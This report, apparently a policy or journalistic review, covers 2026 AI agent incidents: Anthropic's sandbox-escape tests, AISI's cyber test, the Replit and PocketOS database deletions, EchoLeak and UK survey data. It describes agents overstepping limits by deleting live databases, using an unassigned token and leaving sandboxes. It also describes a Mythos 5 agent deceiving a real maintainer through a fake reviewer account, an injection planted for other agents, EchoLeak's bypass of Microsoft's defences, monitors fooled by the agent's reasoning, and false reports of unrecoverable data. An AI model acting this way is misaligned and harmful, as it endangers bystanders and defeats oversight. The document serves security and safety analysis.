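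These figures are less exact than they look because AI models graded most of the results, and a re-run that starts halfway through includes everything the model had already done wrong. Comparisons between versions of a record are more reliable than any single percentage. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, but searches in early December 2026 found no published result.

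Anthropic's September view is better supported than its July one. The open connection explains how Claude reached the internet, and Anthropic is probably right that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the open connection does not explain why a model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so it could publish malware. The operational explanation best fits the January case, where the model tried to give up eight times but Anthropic's software prevented it.

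### Newer models and the monitors

Anthropic also built new simulations to compare its models. In one, the model was given a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, it was given an ordinary programming or data task that it could finish only by getting past its sandbox. The figures below show the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action in the first simulation, or tried to get past the sandbox in the second.

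| Claude model | Harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in both simulations, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The second column shows a clear improvement over time. The only clear improvement in the first column is the recovery after Mythos 5, and the two newest models did worse there than Opus 4.7. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the AI model running each simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The second simulation is still a warning for businesses, since it did not involve hacking.

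Mythos 5's results may be partly due to a decision that Anthropic now regrets. The company trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on tasks with a genuine obstacle, where the only rewarded behaviour was accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Anthropic says it has not found a single root cause.

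The classifiers that detect hacking on Anthropic's commercial products would have blocked all three incidents the company tested. Auto mode, another safeguard on those products, was not designed for hacking exercises. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's.

One of Anthropic's monitors reviews records after the fact, including the model's written reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. An organisation that follows the NCSC's advice to keep both transcripts and sandbox logs should therefore have something check the actions without reading the agent's explanation of them.

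### The effect of a false statement in the prompt

All four models were falsely told that they had no internet access, which seems to have led them into two different mistakes. Mythos 5 and the internal model reasoned that whatever they had reached could not be the real internet, so it had to be a copy. Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 mostly did not consider whether the systems were simulated. They assumed that anything they could reach from the exercise was part of it, so they treated access as permission.

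People make this sort of mistake too. A security guard who has heard that the afternoon's fire alarm is a drill may explain away the first smell of smoke, but probably not flames. Mythos 5 did something close to explaining away flames. None of the published re-runs removed only the false statement from the prompt, so they do not show how much of the behaviour that statement caused.

The models may have been especially ready to believe they were in a simulation because much of their training takes place in simulations. Anthropic found a small number of training runs, about 0.025% for Mythos 5, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website was fake. The websites in those runs were indeed fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm in the new hacking exercise only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, and they were right too.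 But a model that is careful only when it thinks its surroundings are real has to be able to tell whether they are, and Mythos 5 was wrong about this for most of a run of 1,881 actions.

The statement also did not forbid anything. "You do not have internet access" describes the environment, so once it proved false, Claude had no rule about using the internet. "You should not access the internet" would have applied even with an open connection. In August, Anthropic asked its outside testers to write their boundaries as rules of this kind and to list the permitted targets and actions. It also asked them to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and that the task can be solved.

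An instruction is better than a false assurance, but its effect can weaken as the model continues working. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of re-runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. This matches the NCSC's advice to repeat critical instructions but not depend on them.

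Letting a model end its task may be just as useful. In other re-runs, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could stop without penalty if its environment had failed. The model quit within four turns every time if it was told this just after its target went down, but within ten turns in only 40% of re-runs if it was told later, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real.

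## The AI Security Institute's test that reached real people

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range, or simulated network, with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose, unlike in Anthropic's tests, where Claude reached it by mistake. The open connection let AISI's agents download tools.

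According to OpenAI (2026), each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The prompt listed the networks the agent could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds, but gave no rules about using the internet.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions (those beyond the test's intended scope) in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious package in an earlier test.

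| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent pursuing one plan. AISI counted each distinct step separately, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents. For example, submitting malicious code and writing to the person who must approve it count as two actions in the same attack.

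The share of runs in which a model misbehaved is a better measure of how often it did so, and was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are rough because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The other five models did not misbehave, but this is weak evidence that they never would, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance of completing nine runs without incident.

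### The attack on an open-source project

The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram of it from AISI's technical report, with a timeline of 34.5 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise. It found a small project, which SC Media identifies as myNetwork, and mistook it for part of the test. The agent planned to get malicious code into the project and wait for a machine in the cyber range to run it, which would give the agent a way in.

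Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. The agent created a GitHub account and submitted its code as a fix for a crash. It also posted a false bug report containing a prompt injection, in case an AI programming assistant read the report and ran the code. It emailed both maintainers and sent five file transfers under invented names. Some of the messages carried malicious code, while in others the agent only tried to persuade the recipients.

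Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old who had no part in the test, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent publicly denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It then used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had read the code and found nothing wrong. In its reasoning, the agent planned to post this comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would not look coordinated. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

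The maintainer refused the code. The safeguard that worked was the ordinary requirement that a person approve a change before it reaches users. AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, but Demir's warning presumably helped, and it isn't clear what would have happened without it. Many small projects have nobody outside the team reading proposed changes.

A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment built for examining malware, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. If the person had used an ordinary computer, the agent would probably have gained access to it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

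*UK Cyber Test*, an article by the software security company Socket, quotes AISI as saying it had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without prompting. The agent's task was to find a flag, and a maintainer was in the way, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

### Material left for other agents

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. Another message, disguised as an automated notice, falsely told any AI agent reading it that the malicious change had been approved and was waiting to be added.

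Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions happened in a single run. One began when the model found a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. OpenAI says the model used the token to check whether a machine in the range was contacting GitHub for updates. It also tried to get around GitHub's request limits and opened accounts with outside network services. In the other action, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside machine contacted the server.

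OpenAI's agents had communicated through an internal package server that the company controlled. AISI's agents used a public website, so separating their machines could not isolate one run from another. A tester who allows internet access must therefore find and remove anything each run leaves online before starting the next. AISI did this with GitHub's help after the incident, and notified the users the agent had contacted.

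### An alert about Tor

AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

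That response was fast, but the alert came late, since the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert was also partly luck, because it came from general security monitoring triggered by the use of Tor, not by the false identities or the malware. The agent might have used an ordinary connection and carried on for longer if GitHub had not restricted it.

### AISI's explanation

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent kept looking for other ways to finish a hard task. In a number of runs, errors in the prompt made this worse by leading the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. OpenAI's agents had also gone furthest beyond their limits on tasks they could not solve. But the errors don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even with all the instructions they needed.

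AISI also points to the open connection, the lack of monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the lack of any explicit ban on such conduct. AISI had not been sure that models with alignment training needed to be told not to deceive strangers. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as one of five possible factors.

Willison was most surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" once the filters were off as well. He is right about the network, which was at level 1 on the NCSC's scale, unrestricted access. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. But "entirely unsurprising" slightly overstates the case, because agents in 112 of the 122 runs had the same freedom and did nothing that AISI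 counted as unsanctioned.

A simple allowlist might not have solved the problem either. Programmers download many of their tools from GitHub, so a tester would have good reason to put it on the list. The agent could still have submitted its code there. AISI would have needed a control that allowed downloads from the site but blocked posts to it.

No agent escaped its sandbox, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's other systems. The sandbox protected AISI, as intended, but it did not protect a maintainer on GitHub, whom the agents could reach through a connection they had permission to use.

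This incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off a developer's new model, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules, and Demir had spotted the malware before AISI announced anything.

### Whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was real

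In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The evidence was mixed, and Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas". On 23 October, AISI published a longer investigation by its researchers, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers took the record of the main attack as it stood just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They wrote the kind of summary an agent works from after compaction and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then had Mythos 5 continue the task in a simulation, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

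With about four of the statements, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run would have put malicious code in front of the maintainer. Still, a false belief cannot be the main explanation if the model continues just as often when it can state the truth.

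An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This suggests that the lack of a ban in AISI's prompt mattered a good deal. Even so, 3 in 25 is far too many for an agent with an open internet connection. The result may understate what a ban can do, because an operator would normally put one in the prompt, not in a summary.

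The original summaries had described real people as simulated, and the researchers replaced this with neutral wording before they began. In the real test, the false description could carry over from one summary to the next, so compaction can preserve an agent's mistakes as well as lose its instructions.

Mythos 5 also argued badly when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument and looked for them in its answers:

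- 90% cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant.
- 34% argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route the model had found must be the intended one.
- 12% treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the surroundings were artificial.
- 2% used something the model itself had posted on the project's page as evidence.

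Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, as Anthropic had concluded about the model's earlier incident. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how the models reached their decisions, and that they had little information about the training.

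In the simulated runs, models often attacked without ever considering harm to real people or systems. Depending on the model, they considered it in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

### How far the result generalises

AISI cautioned in August that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. The October investigation partly addresses that question. The researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and ran eight models on them several times. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

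| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The problem therefore affects models from more than one developer, although Mythos 5 is clearly the worst. Its 60% figure doesn't predict how it would behave in real tests, because the challenges were designed around this kind of attack.

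Some of the low figures may understate the risk. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 also reasoned mainly about obstacles, and it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher.

The newer Claude models usually declined to attack because it would be harmful or out of scope, as a developer would want. But they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

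GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful with a real maintainer, but Mythos 5's mistake is a reason not to rely on that. Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises. The public cannot get the models in the configurations AISI tested, but some of Anthropic's customers can use a similar setup. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers in the related public model, Fable 5. The lack of classifiers was one condition of AISI's test, and these organisations would reproduce another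 if they gave the model open internet access.

### Changes to AISI's tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. Staff from several AISI teams had done the work with support from the NCSC.

AISI says it has made the three changes it promised to make before resuming the riskiest tests. It tightened its controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each evaluation instead of allowing by default. This brought the cyber ranges into line with AISI's other evaluations, which already had fine-grained network controls. It also introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions.

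Finally, AISI changed how it designs its tests. It now assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and limits in advance what the model could do. It also planned extra checks that each task is correctly described and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks take little effort and would have caught the faulty prompts in July, but some agents had correct instructions and still went out of bounds, so AISI needed the network controls as well.

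AISI also began searching its old tests for behaviour that nobody had noticed. By the time iTnews reported this, AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages.

METR, which reviewed OpenAI's incident, is also due to independently review AISI's, separately from its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. AISI was still settling the review's scope in August and was sharing the transcripts by October, but a search in early December 2026 found no published findings. Until METR reports, the detailed accounts of the incident come from the institute that ran the test and the companies that made the models.

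## Agents in ordinary business use: a deleted database and a leaking assistant

Nearly all of that summer's incidents happened in hacking tests. The testers had told the agents to break into something and had usually switched the filters off. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on a model that the company never intended to sell. A firm whose agent books meetings or repairs a website could fairly object that these incidents have little to do with its own use of agents.

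The objection has some support. AISI had seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and OpenAI found that its production set-up could cut attacks on outside systems by more than 99%. But most of the Claude models Anthropic tested tried to get past their sandbox in some simulations of ordinary programming and data work, though Anthropic had designed those simulations to provoke bad behaviour. Failures at real businesses are better evidence. In some, an agent did damage with access it already had, and in others an assistant followed instructions an outsider had planted.

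### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes an app in plain language and an agent writes the software. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The project was under a "code and action freeze", so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without a person's approval. When Lemkin asked why it had done so, the agent said it had panicked after its database queries came back empty, though such an explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

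The agent's permissions explain more. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit was using one database for previews, testing and live data, so an agent that could change test records could also change real ones. Lemkin's own site, SaaStr, carried a complaint that users could not plan with the agent without exposing the live code to it. The freeze therefore seems to have been only an instruction, like Summer Yue's rule about her inbox seven months later.

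The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. He still lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. After a deletion, it is safer to check the recovery options with the supplier than to rely on the agent that caused it.

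Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company promised Lemkin compensation, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. It also started separating development databases from live ones. That was the most important change, because an agent that can reach only the development database can destroy only test data, even if it ignores an instruction to freeze changes.

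According to Replit's current documentation, the separation between development and live databases is automatic for apps on its newer infrastructure, provided the development database contains data. Owners of some older databases have to turn on an option when they publish. Publishing also copies structural changes from the development database to the live one, so somebody should still review those changes before publishing.

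### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds with a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported the case, based on a post by the founder, Jer Crane.

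Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that a credential did not match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the job.
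4. It sent the request, and Railway deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the live database.

PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane blames Railway, saying it offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones for a single project, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and the easiest route produced the broadest kind.

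Both seem partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but they limited where a token worked and apparently not which actions it allowed. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses. A token limited to the live project could presumably still have deleted the live database.

Crane also writes that the agent admitted to breaking every safety rule it had, but the wording of one rule quoted in the admission did not cover the deletion. That rule prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is software that programmers use to track changes to their code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. A human programmer would still have understood the rule's purpose.

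The agent also wrote that, despite a rule against guessing, it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Such confessions are unreliable, but if this one is accurate, the agent did not know it was deleting live data, so a better rule about live data might not have stopped it.

The loss looked severe at first. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

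PocketOS had all of its data back by the end of April. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab explains that the way the agent deleted the volume had made the backups appear unavailable. The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption for businesses that had never chosen to use an AI agent. Some of them may not have known that their supplier used one.

Railway's main fix was to extend an existing 48-hour delay on deletions to requests from software and to backups. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website already had that long to change their mind, but a deletion request from software took effect at once. The delay is a good safeguard because it works equally well whether a person or an agent made the mistake. However, somebody has to notice the deletion within two days, and the delay does nothing about an agent that alters or copies records.

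Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for AI agents, which has a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived credentials, and claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through it. That claim is too strong, since an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong project. The agent in April also never used that connection. It found a more powerful token and used that instead, and another agent could do the same wherever it can find such a token.

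The objection about test conditions is weakest here. Nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to hack anything, but it searched for a credential nobody had given it for the job and used it. In Anthropic's January test, an early version of the same model had taken control of a stranger's machine with a password from a file. A filter for hacking might not have helped PocketOS, because the request was ordinary and the token was valid. The objection is stronger for the worst behaviour of the summer. Neither Replit's agent nor Cursor's invented a false identity or spent days attacking another company, and the evidence for such conduct still comes from tests.

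### EchoLeak

Neither deletion involved an attacker. In June 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that would have let an outsider steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software.

Copilot answers questions about a user's work by searching their emails, documents and chats and passing the relevant material to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker could exploit this by sending the user an email. The text looked like a message to the recipient but was worded so that a model would treat it as instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The user did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

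Later, the user would ask Copilot an ordinary question. If the search picked up both the attacker's email and confidential documents, the model would follow the instructions planted in the email and write an answer containing a web address with some of the confidential information in it. The user's software would then contact that address automatically, as if to load a picture, and the attacker would receive the information.

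Microsoft had defences at several of these points. It filtered for prompt injection, removed outside links from answers, and allowed pictures to load only from approved sites. The researchers found a way past each of them. The approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere on request, so it could be used to reach sites that weren't on the list. OpenAI's package server gave its agents a similar route to the internet a year later.

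Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers without customers having to do anything, and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak proved that such an attack was possible against a widely used product with its normal protections on, but nobody is known to have lost data.

The Copilot leak also shows why read-only access can be dangerous. Copilot did not need permission to send, change or delete anything. An assistant can leak if it can read private information, it also reads text from strangers, and there is some way for information to get out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The way out is easy to miss because it may not be on the assistant's list of tools. It can be a picture that loads automatically, a link that the user clicks or a search query sent to another company.

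If an office manager gives an assistant read-only access to a mailbox, the first two conditions are met, because anyone can email that address. The manager then has to rely on blocking every route by which data could leave, which Microsoft tried and failed to do. Removing one of the other conditions is often easier. An assistant that answers staff questions from the company handbook never reads anything from a stranger, and one that sorts enquiries from the public doesn't need access to the payroll.

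### Why the NCSC does not expect a complete fix

Security specialists have solved a problem that looks very similar, called SQL injection. Many programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website asks for a customer's surname and puts whatever the visitor types into a command that looks up the account. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it and return everybody's records. This was a common problem for websites for years.

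The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever goes into the blank as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that language models have no equivalent. A model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text it has been given. That text includes both the developer's instructions and the stranger's email, and the model has no separate place for material it must never obey.

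His example is a recruiter's system instructed to score each CV against the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The developer can mark where the CV begins and ends, or use a model trained to give less weight to instructions inside documents. Both make the attack harder, but neither rules it out, because the marks are just more text and the training only changes what the model is likely to do. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, since an attacker can reword the request endlessly.

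David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, a reference to the confused deputy problem, which the May guidance also described. He advises organisations to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the system can do when one does. He also warns buyers against any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

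He recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. This would have prevented EchoLeak, because a stranger has no right to read the company's documents.

A strict version of the rule, however, would prohibit an assistant like Copilot from combining the two kinds of material, such as by checking a client's email against an internal price list. Much of the assistant's value comes from such tasks, so many firms will probably choose to accept some risk instead. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will usually need several attempts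 to get the wording right and the failures may give an early warning.

### How often injection works on current agents

The July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, found that current models differ widely in how often prompt injection succeeds against them.

An attacker can send many emails at almost no cost, so a business should care about the chance that at least one works. The table shows this chance for ten emails and for a thousand, based on the success rates from that test and assuming that each email has the same independent chance of success.

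| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 19.03% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 88% | Almost certain |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with reviewer) | 45% | Almost certain |
| 0.09% (latest Claude models, average) | 0.9% | 59% |

The assumption is rough. It makes the figures too high if an attacker resends the same email, because a model that resists it once will probably resist an identical copy, and too low if the attacker learns from each failure instead of repeating a fixed list.

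A rate of 0.09% is far lower than 19%, and it weakens any claim that prompt injection makes agents unusable. It does not refute David C's argument, because the test covered 72 scenarios that the testers had thought of, whereas a parameterised query also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A business whose agent reads a few dozen emails a day from known suppliers could reasonably be reassured by the lower figure, but one that publishes its agent's address and gives the agent access to customers' medical records should not be.

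### UK organisations and their security measures

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office survey organisations each year on how they deal with cyber security. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) asked about AI for the first time, in interviews with 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It found that 21% of all businesses and 45% of large ones had adopted some AI tools. Another 4% of all businesses were adopting them, and 6% were actively considering it.

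These three groups together made up 31% of businesses, and only 24% of that combined group said they had any security practices to manage the risks of AI. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans. The results for charities were similar, with 18% using AI tools and 27% of the combined group having security practices.

The 24% is a share of a group that includes businesses only thinking about AI, which had less reason to have security practices in place. But 24% of 31% is about 7% of all businesses. Even if all of them were already using AI, they would make up only about a third of the 21% that were. So at least roughly two thirds of the businesses using AI tools in late 2025 reported no security practices for them.

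Other official surveys give different figures for how many businesses use AI. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* interviewed 3,500 businesses in early 2025, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) regularly asks businesses about their AI use.

| Survey | Date of survey | Businesses covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, AI adoption | February to May 2025 | 5 or more staff | 16% |
| DSIT, security breaches | August to December 2025 | Micro to large | 21% |
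| ONS | June 2026 | 10 or more staff | 35% |

The three rows can't be read as a trend because the surveys covered different businesses and asked different questions. The ONS series does show a trend on its own, since its figure was about 12% in late 2023.

In DSIT's survey of early 2025, 7% of the businesses using AI were using "agentic AI", or about one in 90 of all businesses. That figure is now far out of date, because agents have improved a great deal and suppliers have built them into common office software. The breaches survey covered only AI in general, and the ONS breakdown by technology does not list agents separately.

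Managers may also not know about all the AI used in their business. DSIT acknowledges that its adoption survey, which interviewed whoever was responsible for technology, could not detect tools that staff use without telling anyone. ONS found that 55% of working people used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while 35% of businesses reported using it. Personal study and differences in how the questions were asked must explain some of that gap, but some of it is probably due to staff using tools that nobody has checked.

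The breaches survey also gives less direct evidence of how well businesses could cope with failures like those at PocketOS and Replit. Some 88% of businesses had some kind of backup, though the survey did not cover whether the same credential could delete both the data and the backup. Only 25% had a formal incident response plan, and 15% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. PocketOS's customers were exposed entirely through PocketOS, which was itself exposed through its own supplier.

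Official advice may not reach many of these businesses directly. When the survey asked where they had looked for cyber security information or guidance, only 1% named the NCSC. The most common source, at 27%, was an outside consultant or IT provider. If a small firm hears about the August advice, it is therefore more likely to hear from a consultant or provider than from the NCSC.

### The missing denominator

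Deletions like those at Replit and PocketOS have happened elsewhere. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for protecting data from AI systems, so it has an interest in a high number, but the number would be hard to interpret even if it came from a disinterested source.

Calculating how often agents fail would also require knowing how many of their actions didn't fail. Anthropic studied nearly a million tool uses and classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, or about 8,000 actions in one company's sample. Most were presumably what the customer wanted. The 188 bad outcomes would be a tiny fraction of all actions by every company's agents. But nobody knows how many bad outcomes went unreported, and it could be the great majority.

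Whether a case becomes public has little to do with how typical it is. Lemkin and Crane both run businesses in the software industry and posted about their losses to large audiences. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. A plumbing firm that lost its customer list in the same way probably wouldn't make the news, and a bank might work hard to keep such a loss private. Leaks are even less visible than deletions, because the victim still has the data.

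The official statistics do not fill the gap. The breaches survey counts only incidents that organisations noticed and were willing to report, and it uses categories such as phishing, malware and unauthorised access. A firm whose own agent deleted its database with a valid token would have no obvious category to report it under.

The public cases are still useful for learning how agents fail. The PocketOS case alone is enough to justify searching a company's files for forgotten tokens. To calculate a failure rate, a business has to use its own agents' logs and divide the number of actions that staff had to reverse by the total number of actions.

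## Using agents to defend networks: the cost of holding back

The failures at Replit and PocketOS are good reasons to give agents less freedom, but attackers use agents too, without waiting for a risk assessment. A company that spends a year deciding whether to trust a security agent may spend that year defending its network manually against agents that run day and night. An organisation should therefore weigh the risk of delay against the risk of an agent's mistakes.

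The NCSC has taken this argument seriously. In spring 2026 it wrote a post with AISI on how AI could help defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* summarises three uses: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

Hardening means removing weaknesses before an attacker finds them. At PocketOS, for example, an agent told to search for tokens with too many permissions and report them might have found the one that made the damage possible in time for staff to cancel it.

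Detection means picking out the few signs of an attack from much routine activity, and investigation means working out what the attacker did. Hugging Face used language models for both in July. Response means acting on the findings, for example by blocking an address, cancelling a credential or disconnecting a computer.

The risk depends on whether the agent changes anything. If it wrongly reports a weak password, it wastes a few minutes, but if it wrongly blocks something, it can stop people working. AISI and the NCSC advised organisations to build the foundations early, so that defenders could keep an advantage as AI improved.

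### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

The NCSC was more guarded on 21 September, when it published "One does not simply defend agentically" by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives a full account of the post.

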